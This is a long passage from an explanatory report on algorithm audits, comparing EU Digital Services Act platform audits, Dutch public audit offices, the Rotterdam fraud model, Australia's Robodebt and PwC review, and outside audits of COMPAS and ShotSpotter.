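| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
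| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Said it had validated how YouTube sorts adults from minors, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed minors no adverts | Relied on no comparable test of age detection |
| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved options | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

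KPMG did not examine TikTok's age detection because the Commission was investigating how the service protected minors. Some other differences between the audits reflect how the services work, since a platform that shows minors no adverts needs a different test from one that shows them adverts. But EY used a more demanding test of recommendation settings at YouTube than at Facebook, and its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions.

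Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok fared worse where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions based on claims without supporting figures. If this pattern is general, an auditor can hurt its client by being open about what it could not test. The study covers only four public reports from the first round, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. A year later, KPMG found that the 2025 reports still disclosed their testing methods inconsistently.

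Auditors were especially reluctant to judge recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents to confirm that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description, but this does not show whether the recommendations harm anyone.

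An auditor who checks only that a setting exists can miss problems with how it works. For example, the Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, but campaigners complained that Facebook users had to keep choosing this option because their choice did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

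In the 2025 round, auditors reached no negative conclusions on the duties specific to recommender systems, but 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. This difference suggests that auditors find fault most readily where the law gives them something definite to measure. Late notices are easy to count, so the difference doesn't prove that auditors were lenient about recommender systems.

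Solarova and colleagues propose using automated accounts that behave like real users and recording what the platform shows them. The Commission's rules already allow such tests, and require tests when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. Reports from regulators can be grounds for doubt, so most auditors could have experimented more than they did.

### Silence during investigations

Auditors often gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised firms not to give a conclusion in many such cases.

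The firms argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. The rules let an auditor withhold a conclusion if it lacks enough evidence, and a firm that clears a platform shortly before the Commission fines that platform could face legal claims as well as embarrassment. But the Commission could hold unseen evidence about any duty, and Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 exempts duties under investigation. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests related to the investigation.

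An auditor that withholds a conclusion avoids both the risk of wrongly passing the company and the risk of losing it as a client. The public then gets no independent assessment of the duties that regulators think the company is most likely to have broken.

### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor, FTI, did give conclusions on duties under investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. FTI also reported in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which X published, that X appeared to treat accounts that were verified or had large followings differently when enforcing its rules.

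In its audit implementation report, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Albert suggests that X could have expected BDO to withhold its opinion on the duties under investigation, as it did. He also notes that other EU audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically, and no document has emerged to show why X switched.

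BDO said it could not reach a conclusion on ten provisions because of the Commission's proceedings. Of the other 65, it rated 51 positive or positive with comments. For the remaining 14, nothing had happened during the year to trigger the duty, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten unresolved provisions, but wrote that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the investigations.

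BDO's negative opinion does not match the Commission's definition, under which an overall opinion is negative if the auditor has found at least one breach. BDO found none, but its opinion is one of the 19 negative opinions in the 2025 count. EY faced the same difficulty at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found three breaches:

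| Commission's finding | Article | BDO's conclusion for 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| The blue "verified" badge misled users, because anyone could pay for it | 25 | None, under investigation |
| The public archive of adverts lacked essential information and was hard to use | 39 | None, under investigation |
| X obstructed researchers' access to public data | 40(12) | None, under investigation |

BDO said nothing about any of these points, so its audit gave X's users no warning of the breaches that led to the fine. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, so this gap lasted through a full audit year. The Commission's decision did not cover X's handling of systemic risk, so FTI's harshest conclusions remain untested. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

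BDO also disclaims responsibility to anyone except X, as far as the law allows, so a user or advertiser who relied on its report would struggle to claim damages. It gives no assurance about X's audit implementation report. A platform's account of what it has fixed can therefore go unchecked until the next yearly audit, which another firm may carry out.

### How frank the paid auditors were

Defenders of the system can cite the negative conclusions as evidence that paid auditors will criticise their clients. In the best examples, FTI criticised X in areas where other firms stayed silent, and it failed Pornhub twice on the same serious issue. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, but in 2025 the auditor it had chosen to keep gave it the highest share of any service. That share may be inflated, because the auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law and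 KPMG applied it to every obligation within the article.

Companies usually kept auditors that gave them bad news. Of the 19 services audited in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditor for the second. Sixteen had received negative overall opinions, so at least 14 kept the firm that gave them one. This is better evidence of tolerance than the negative opinions alone, though it may only mean that a negative opinion does a platform little harm when nearly every platform gets one. X dropped the auditor whose criticism went furthest beyond other auditors', while Pornhub kept FTI after it reached a negative conclusion on a central issue.

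These examples show that auditors can criticize the companies that pay them. They cannot show how many faults auditors missed or understated, because nobody has repeated a random sample of the audits, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, and there is no comparison group of similar platforms whose auditors the Commission chose and paid.

### What a mandate leaves to the client

The European law leaves fewer decisions to the company buying the audit than New York's does. The European Commission decides which platforms need an audit, the law lists the duties to be audited, and the public can read the results. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 designated services with an audit due had published one, compared with 18 of the 391 employers that the students checked in New York. These figures can't be compared directly as compliance rates, because many of the employers may have had no tool that the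 law covered. How many is unclear, because New York lets employers decide whether the law covers their tools.

Both laws let the audited company choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. In New York, the company also has a large say in whether an audit becomes public. Under the European law, a platform can still influence the substance of its audit, mainly by defining terms such as "promptly" or "frequently" for itself, which partly sets the benchmark it is audited against.

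A regulator can take back some of that influence without paying for the audits, by publishing benchmarks. The Commission did this in July 2025 with non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, under which, for example, asking users to state their age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir found that in 2026 most companies compared their child-protection measures with the guidelines, which gives auditors a standard that the client did not write.

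## Audits of government algorithms by public audit offices and hired firms

Government agencies use algorithms to award benefits, check passport photographs and choose whom to investigate for fraud. A public audit office can examine such a system on its own initiative, or the agency that runs it can hire a consultancy and set the terms of the audit.

### The powers of a public audit office

A public audit office gets its task from the law, not from a contract with the auditee. The Dutch constitution provides for a national court of audit, whose members stay in office until they resign or reach retirement age, so a minister cannot replace them after a bad report. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit, on conference Better Algorithms*, said that the court examines the ministries' annual reports to judge how ministers account for spending, management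 and results. He expected algorithms to become a growing part of that work.

Such offices typically have four other protections:

- Parliament votes their budget, so the agency under audit has no fee to withhold.
- They choose what to examine, and can return to a subject that an agency would prefer to forget.
- The law lets them demand documents and data.
- They publish their reports and send them to parliament, so an agency cannot bury the findings.

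In the simple model of an auditor's incentives, these protections bring V, the value of keeping the client, close to zero. They also let an audit office check another public body's work. In 2025, for example, the New York State Comptroller re-examined companies that the city department had already reviewed.

An audit office can usually only recommend that an agency change an algorithm or stop using it, and the agency, its minister or parliament must act on the recommendation. Agencies normally comment on a draft of the report first, which catches errors but also lets them press for milder wording. Audit offices also compete with better-paying employers for people who can examine code and statistical models. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public audit offices, says that algorithms can turn government operations into a "black box" and that auditors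 have had few guidelines for judging them.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy and general IT controls, and addresses ethical questions in each area. The report also concluded that the government designed its use of algorithms more around its own interests than those of citizens.

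The Court consulted many government organisations when it developed the framework, so future auditees had some influence over the criteria, as online platforms do under the Digital Services Act. But the Court applied the same criteria to every organisation, and none could substitute its own benchmark.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and algorithm types, and considered only algorithms in current use. One simply found the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated decisions about housing benefit, Covid-19 support for businesses or fitness to drive. According to the Dutch edition, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, the auditors included simple algorithms because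 these can affect citizens just as much as complex ones.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The auditors found these weaknesses in the other six:

| Organisation | Use of the algorithm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether a foreign national has already registered | Outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
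| National Office for Identity Data | Judging the quality of passport photographs | Same problem with outsourcing; could not verify that the algorithm judged photographs correctly |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Awarding Covid-19 support | Weak general IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awarding housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Weak general IT controls |

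Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without permission could therefore have altered or leaked records, even if the algorithm worked properly.

The Court publicly named individual agencies and warned that the passport-photo system could lead to discrimination. Many of its findings concerned missing safeguards rather than proven harm. For example, the police had not checked their forecasts for bias, which leaves open whether the forecasts were biased. The auditors had deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

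The Court reported that the State Secretary for Digitisation took immediate action. She promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to tell parliament about any further measures before the summer recess. The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off is not always the safest response. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

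A later Dutch audit, reported in October 2024, covered many more systems and found that 70 government departments and agencies were using AI (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Of the systems in use, 124 processed information and 82 had regulatory or compliance roles. Most were classed as "minimal risk", although the auditors said such systems could still threaten privacy. A count like this helps parliament see where agencies use AI, but it does not establish whether any particular system treats people fairly.

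### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Two sets of outsiders examined the same algorithm in Rotterdam, so a public auditor's work can be compared with a more technical inquiry. The city used a machine-learning model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had automatically put thousands of people with high scores under investigation since 2018, and hundreds had lost their benefits.

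*Rotterdam Risk Scores* identifies the method as gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether they are above a certain age. The computer builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors that remain. The final score combines all of them, so the effect of one characteristic can depend on a person's other characteristics.

In April 2021, the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), an exploratory study of the ethics of algorithms across the city government. Its main finding, as summarised in a question in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), was that the city used predictive algorithms for many tasks but had too little control over risks to transparency, responsibility and fairness.

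According to another question in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the audit also concluded that variables in the fraud model such as low literacy could bring in ethnic background indirectly, so that some people faced a higher chance of investigation. Removing ethnicity from the data would not prevent this if the remaining variables were closely related to it.

The city executive accepted all the recommendations. By July 2021, the city planned to hire an algorithm expert, give its privacy officer more duties and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). It also paused the model that year. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED attribute the pause to auditors' findings that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results.

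In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a much closer examination of the model. Lighthouse Reports (2023) had made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that Rotterdam was the only city to provide the model file and other technical documents, after a year of negotiation. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of charts they sent.

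With the model and data, the reporters could reconstruct the system and see how it scored people. An investigator with this access can change one characteristic in a person's record, such as fluency in Dutch, keep the rest the same, and measure how much the score changes. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe the reporters' tests as realistic and note that the tests used anonymised data about residents.

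The reconstruction showed how being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch affected the score. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and that basic flaws made it inaccurate and unfair. The audit office had identified a way the model could discriminate, and the reporters were able to test whether it did.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so the audit office had no such tests to review. Someone had to do that testing from scratch, which required more than a list of the model's variables.

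A public audit office normally has stronger rights to a city's files than a newspaper, so legal access is unlikely to be the main reason the reporters went further. They investigated for two years and focused mainly on one model, whereas the audit office reviewed how the whole city used algorithms. The reporters also had the technical skills to rebuild the model.

The audit office was also willing to criticise the city. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* called the office's 2021 report extremely critical and described a second audit, which the city council requested, as milder. The first audit also came in time to affect people on benefits, since the city had already paused the model for about two years when the reporters published their evidence of discrimination.

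### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler algorithm, with no machine learning. Officials wrote a fixed rule for estimating people's income, and a computer applied it. The Department of Human Services used the rule to decide whether people had received too much in benefits, sometimes years earlier.

Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints a public inquiry's description of how the scheme checked people's earnings. A computer compared the earnings people had reported to the department with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period it covered.

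Suppose a worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and drew benefits for the next 13. The worker's income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule would treat the worker as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when the worker had earned nothing. It could then produce a debt even though the department had paid the right amount.

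Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income might not comply with the law. The government went ahead and initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

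### What the department bought from PwC

By early 2017 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism. On 31 January Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, phoned a senior partner at the consultancy PwC to discuss an outside review. The department agreed to pay A$853,859 before tax, half after PwC analysed the existing system and half when it finished an implementation plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails, contracts and testimony.

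PwC and the department settled the proposal in just over a week, and a department official asked for changes to its wording. The new wording replaced a reference to "debt identification and recovery processes" with one to activities for deterring, detecting and investigating suspected fraud and compliance cases. Shane West, a PwC partner, later said the references to debt were removed because the review was not supposed to cover debt collection.

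PwC had its own reasons to limit the work, so the narrow scope did not come only from the department. After a newspaper reported that opposition parties were likely to force an inquiry into Robodebt, a member of the firm told colleagues it was "critical that the scope of work is tight".

The final proposal included a question about the legal basis of the department's compliance rules. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the scope did not include checking whether averaging produced accurate debts. PwC could therefore have completed every agreed task without testing the scheme's central assumption.

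The contract also had PwC help change the system it was reviewing. The proposal described an "independent review", but Jason McNamara, the manager in charge, testified that he was buying "arms, legs and brains" and cared more about outcomes than reports. PwC helped write new criteria for selecting people more likely to have debts and supplied a project manager to help make changes. An auditor that helps rebuild a system has a harder time judging it impartially, which is why New York's rules on hiring tools disqualify auditors who have worked on the tool.

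Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of the department, closely supervised PwC and repeatedly asked for changes to the slides it was preparing for the minister. Many of her comments were about presentation, dates or missing figures. On 17 April she also asked PwC to add a clear statement that an online system was the right approach, if that was its view, because the media had questioned this. PwC's senior partner agreed 13 minutes later.

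Eleven days after that exchange, West wanted to discuss how far PwC was "selling the message of Malisa in particular" instead of presenting its own analysis. He also worried that the department would not make the changes the scheme needed. Around 23 May, before PwC had delivered its report, the department issued a second work order for help with implementation. The prospect of such work is part of V in the simple model, although no document shows that PwC changed a finding to win it.

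### A report paid for but not delivered

The contract called for a written report at the end of the review. On 30 May a PwC employee circulated a 106-page draft to the partners. According to its executive summary, the overall intent of the government's measures was acceptable, but the department needed to redesign how it carried them out, and the forecast savings needed "robust revision". In the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, the minister describes a final draft of about 93 pages that PwC had promised to deliver on 2 June.

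The department never received the final report. McNamara had received a printed draft on 4 May, but there is no sign that he shared it with anyone else in the department. On 5 June an official asked PwC for its last invoice. The firm billed for an "implementation strategy" and an "implementation roadmap", and the department paid in full. Neither side has a written record of why the report was not delivered.

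Two inquiries reached different conclusions about who stopped it. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell thought the details would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard further evidence and concluded that Golightly had probably made the decision without Campbell. It also found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Both inquiries relied on inference because nobody remembered giving or receiving the instruction.

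The inquiries also disagreed about how much the report would have added to the slides PwC showed the minister on 22 May. The Royal Commission considered the report far more extensive and critical, and read the draft as showing that the scheme would miss its savings target, was producing many inaccurate debts and had failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found the slides no less damning in substance, and McNamara testified that the report was "just like more words".

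If the National Anti-Corruption Commission is right, the department was not hiding the problems from its minister. Officials feared that someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom-of-information law, whereas the slides were protected as Cabinet documents. The people receiving debt notices still could not have read PwC's criticism.

In July 2023 Crikey (2023) reported that PwC would repay the whole fee and had parted ways with a partner who had given evidence to the Royal Commission.

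### An independent investigation that officials misled

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined Robodebt at almost the same time as PwC. He opened his inquiry in January 2017 without a request from the department, and his report in April concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy. His office is not a public audit office, but the department did not choose, pay or instruct him.

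Officials kept important information from the Ombudsman. The Department of Social Services told him that the scheme had changed since the department's lawyers gave their cautious advice in 2014. The Royal Commission found this explanation dishonest. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it classed as corrupt conduct. It did not have enough admissible evidence to recommend a prosecution.

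The Ombudsman's favourable conclusion then helped protect the scheme. In early 2018, lawyers at the Department of Human Services defended averaging in internal advice, noting that the Ombudsman had not found it improper or unlawful. A published report from an independent body can be more useful to an agency than a consultant's report, because outsiders have more reason to trust it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agency heads and staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman be given an additional power to obtain information, equivalent to one the national Auditor-General already held. It also proposed that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, including their technical design, fairness and ease of use. The Australian Government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, some only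 in principle.

### How much the agency's control explains

| Examination | Who set the scope | What it examined | What became of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The Court | Safeguards for nine algorithms | Published, with each agency named |
| Rotterdam audit office | The audit office | Risks from algorithms across the city government | Published; the city accepted every recommendation |
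| Lighthouse Reports and WIRED | The reporters | How one model scored people | Published |
| PwC | The department and PwC | How the department ran Robodebt and could redesign it | Slides for the minister; no final report |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | The Ombudsman | Robodebt's operation and legality | Published, with a mistaken conclusion about legality |

Nobody outside government read PwC's findings, probably because the department controlled the audit. It could waive the report, pay PwC and keep the slides confidential. The Dutch audit offices decided for themselves to publish, so an agency that disliked their conclusions could not have stopped them in the same way.

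It is less clear that the agency's control explains the review's narrow scope. PwC also wanted limits, and the department needed to fix an already troubled scheme quickly. The Ombudsman had more freedom and considered averaging, but failed to establish that it was unlawful. PwC might therefore have made the same mistake under a wider contract, especially if officials had withheld the same legal advice.

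The evidence about PwC's candour is mixed. The firm accepted a politically useful sentence from its client, but it also drafted a report calling for a redesign and told the minister about serious problems. The Dutch auditors look more candid because they published their criticism, but readers can't compare the Dutch auditors' early drafts with the final versions, as investigators could with PwC's.

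Technical skill mattered much more in Rotterdam than in Australia. Measuring discrimination in hundreds of linked decisions requires the model, suitable data and people who can run tests. Finding the flaw in Robodebt required knowledge of the law on fortnightly income and one example of a person with uneven earnings, so a shortage of machine-learning experts cannot explain why the scheme survived two outside reviews.

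These cases are too different and too well known to show how often hired firms produce weaker audits than public offices. A consultancy review that an agency quietly used to fix a problem would attract little attention, and an undelivered report might attract none. The public learned the details of PwC's draft because the Royal Commission could compel witnesses to appear and issued 180 notices demanding documents.

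## Audits by journalists, campaigners and academics, compared with audits the owner bought

Journalists, campaigners and academics cannot compel witnesses as a royal commission can, and they often examine systems against the owners' wishes. They choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they have to work with whatever records and outputs they can get. A few American systems have had both outside audits and audits the owner bought, so the two can be compared.

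### How outsiders get their evidence

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents and data. For example, Lipton, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, asked Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for the 15 bids to build its child-welfare algorithm, the notes of the committee that judged them and everything the winning team had delivered. These laws generally don't cover private companies, so they are most useful for software that a government has built or bought. Even then, the agency may withhold material that the vendor considers a trade secret.

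ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used court records to check the predictions of COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for rating how likely defendants are to commit another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Lawsuits can also bring out private documents, though companies resist. According to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings*, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter fought in court to keep secret its written instructions to staff on when to alert police.

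Outsiders can test some systems from the user's side, as the Wall Street Journal did with its 100 TikTok accounts. The tester controls what each account watches, which makes it easier to work out what the algorithm responds to. But artificial accounts may not behave like real people. Data donated by real users avoids that problem. Researchers at New York University, for instance, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. But volunteers are rarely typical of all users, so their data cannot easily show how common something is among users as a whole.

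Occasionally outsiders get the model itself, as reporters did in Rotterdam, and can test it directly.

### What outsiders gain and lose

Outsiders can ask about people the owner has little reason to put first. Raji and colleagues note that a company that makes software for the police naturally attends to what the police want, which may differ from what people in the neighbourhoods they patrol want. Outsiders can also expose gaps in official tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside study, *Gender Shades*, the institute measured them and found that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

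An outside auditor can publish a report and its data without a client's approval, but the owner usually keeps the most useful evidence private. Northpointe calculates its scores from 137 questions and, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, described the basics of its formula but withheld the exact calculations as proprietary. The reporters could measure how often the scores were wrong, but could not trace a difference between groups to particular answers.

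Access can also change over time. Eubanks (2018), a political scientist, had the list of variables in the Allegheny algorithm, but the county and its contractors refused to give her the weights, so she could not tell how each variable affected a family's score. Two years later, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) said that the weights were available on request and that it invited researchers to use its data.

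Outsiders may also misread records they did not create. A code in a police database may mean "no crime occurred" or only "the officers found nothing on their first visit". An auditor working inside the organisation can ask the people who enter the codes what each one means.

Outside auditors also face greater legal risks than hired ones, who have the owner's permission to examine the system. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji, *Outsider Oversight*'s lead author, says that outside auditors in the United States lack legal protection, and that some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop them gathering data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers who ran the advert project, saying they had collected data without authorisation. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that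 had published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. Even a group that wins has to find lawyers and spend time on its defence.

### The outsiders' own incentives

Outside auditors have no contract with the owner to lose, but they depend on donors, readers or other clients. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit group of statisticians, audited the Allegheny algorithm together. Both receive grants from the MacArthur Foundation, which publicised their critical findings. A grant does not determine a result, but a group whose mission is to oppose unjust surveillance has more use for evidence of harm than for evidence that a system works well.

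Some outsiders are also taking part in a legal dispute. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation separate from the MacArthur Foundation, included its ShotSpotter study in a court brief supporting a criminal defendant who wanted a hearing on whether ShotSpotter's alerts were reliable. Lawyers in that position have a reason to present the evidence in the way that most helps their side.

Journalists and academics have a milder version of the same problem, because news and journal editors prefer striking results. Suppose 20 teams each test a different fair system, using a method that wrongly detects bias 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team will find bias is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If only that team publishes, readers will see one alarming report and none of the reassuring ones. Auditor shopping has the opposite effect, because the client publishes only a pass.

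Outsiders also tend to audit systems that already look suspicious, or that belong to public bodies whose records they can request. The share of outside audits that find serious faults is therefore a poor guide to how common such faults are across all systems.

The target of an outside audit has the motive and the knowledge to attack any mistakes, which is one check on these biases. Northpointe replied to ProPublica, and ShotSpotter's maker paid for a detailed critique of the MacArthur Justice Center's study. Private audits seldom face such hostile readers. In the simple model of an auditor's incentives, publishing the data raises p, the chance that someone finds an error, though an advocate may lose little if opponents find it.

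### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

ProPublica's analysis shows how two parties can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Larson and colleagues counted a medium or high COMPAS rating as a prediction that a defendant would reoffend, then checked whether the defendant had a new offence on record within two years.

| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffended, rated medium or high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
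| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those rated low risk who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated medium or high risk. For Black defendants, it is 45% (805 of 1,795). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated low risk. By these measures, the tool's mistakes did more harm to Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them.

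Northpointe used a different test of fairness, checking whether Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at the same rate, a property called calibration. The last two rows of the table give a rough check. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. These figures are close, and Northpointe concluded that the tool was unbiased.

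ProPublica replied that Northpointe's measure suited its customers, mainly judges, but that the results looked very different to defendants the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals. A judge who sees a high rating wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high rating anyway.

When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot fully satisfy both standards. The relevant quantities are:

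- r, the share of a group that reoffends;
- s, the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend;
- m, the false negative rate.

The false positive rate is then

r ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − s) ÷ s × (1 − m)

A tool's higher-risk ratings can be equally likely to be correct in two groups even when its false positive rates differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in the first group and 400 in the second. In both groups, the tool gives a higher-risk rating to 70% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people with that rating reoffend. In the first group, the rating is correct for 350 people and wrong for about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, about 187 of the 600 people who do not reoffend are wrongly rated higher risk, a rate of 31%.

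In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some conflict between the two standards was unavoidable. The formula does not determine which standard a court should prefer. Both sides also relied on police and court records. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, those records exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and a tool can look calibrated while repeating that bias.

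ProPublica made an error in preparing the data. Among people scored too recently to have a full two-year record, its two-year dataset kept those who had reoffended and left out those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the calibration figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Another researcher could find the mistake because ProPublica had released its data.

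### Four audits of ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses outdoor microphones to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out suspicious sounds, and an employee listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, says the system is 97% accurate.

The company commissioned Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy, to check that figure. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reported 97.69% accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with false alarms making up only 0.36% of alerts. The consultants had data on more than 670,000 alerts, but they counted an alert as an error only if a police customer reported it and the company agreed. If officers found nothing and did not complain, the alert counted as correct.

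Because some customers might rarely report errors, Edgeworth Analytics recalculated accuracy without the tenth of customers that reported the fewest, and it fell by less than one percentage point. This is a reasonable way to check for a few inattentive police departments, but it cannot reveal underreporting by most departments. The MacArthur Justice Center says that Chicago police never complained to the company when an alert led them to nothing. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argued that the company's accuracy figures lacked a reasonable level of scientific rigour.

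The MacArthur Justice Center had used Chicago's dispatch records to check what officers found when they arrived. It reported that 89% of deployments from July 2019 to mid-April 2021, more than 40,000 in all, produced no evidence of gun crime, and it called these "unfounded". Edgeworth Analytics examined the same records in *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021), also commissioned by the company, and objected that the codes captured only the first response. A wounded person might already have left for hospital, or a resident might find a bullet hole the next day.

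The consultants supported this objection with data from emergency calls. In districts with ShotSpotter, people made 2,897 calls to report that someone had been shot, but only 49% of those calls ended with a gun-related code. Some callers may have been mistaken, but it is unlikely that half of them were, so the codes probably miss many real shootings.

That weakens the case for calling the alerts "unfounded", but it doesn't show that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. If the codes had also missed half the gun crimes behind ShotSpotter alerts, about 22% of alerts would have involved a gun crime, instead of 11%. The true figure could be higher still, because a shot that hits nobody usually leaves less evidence than one that injures someone.

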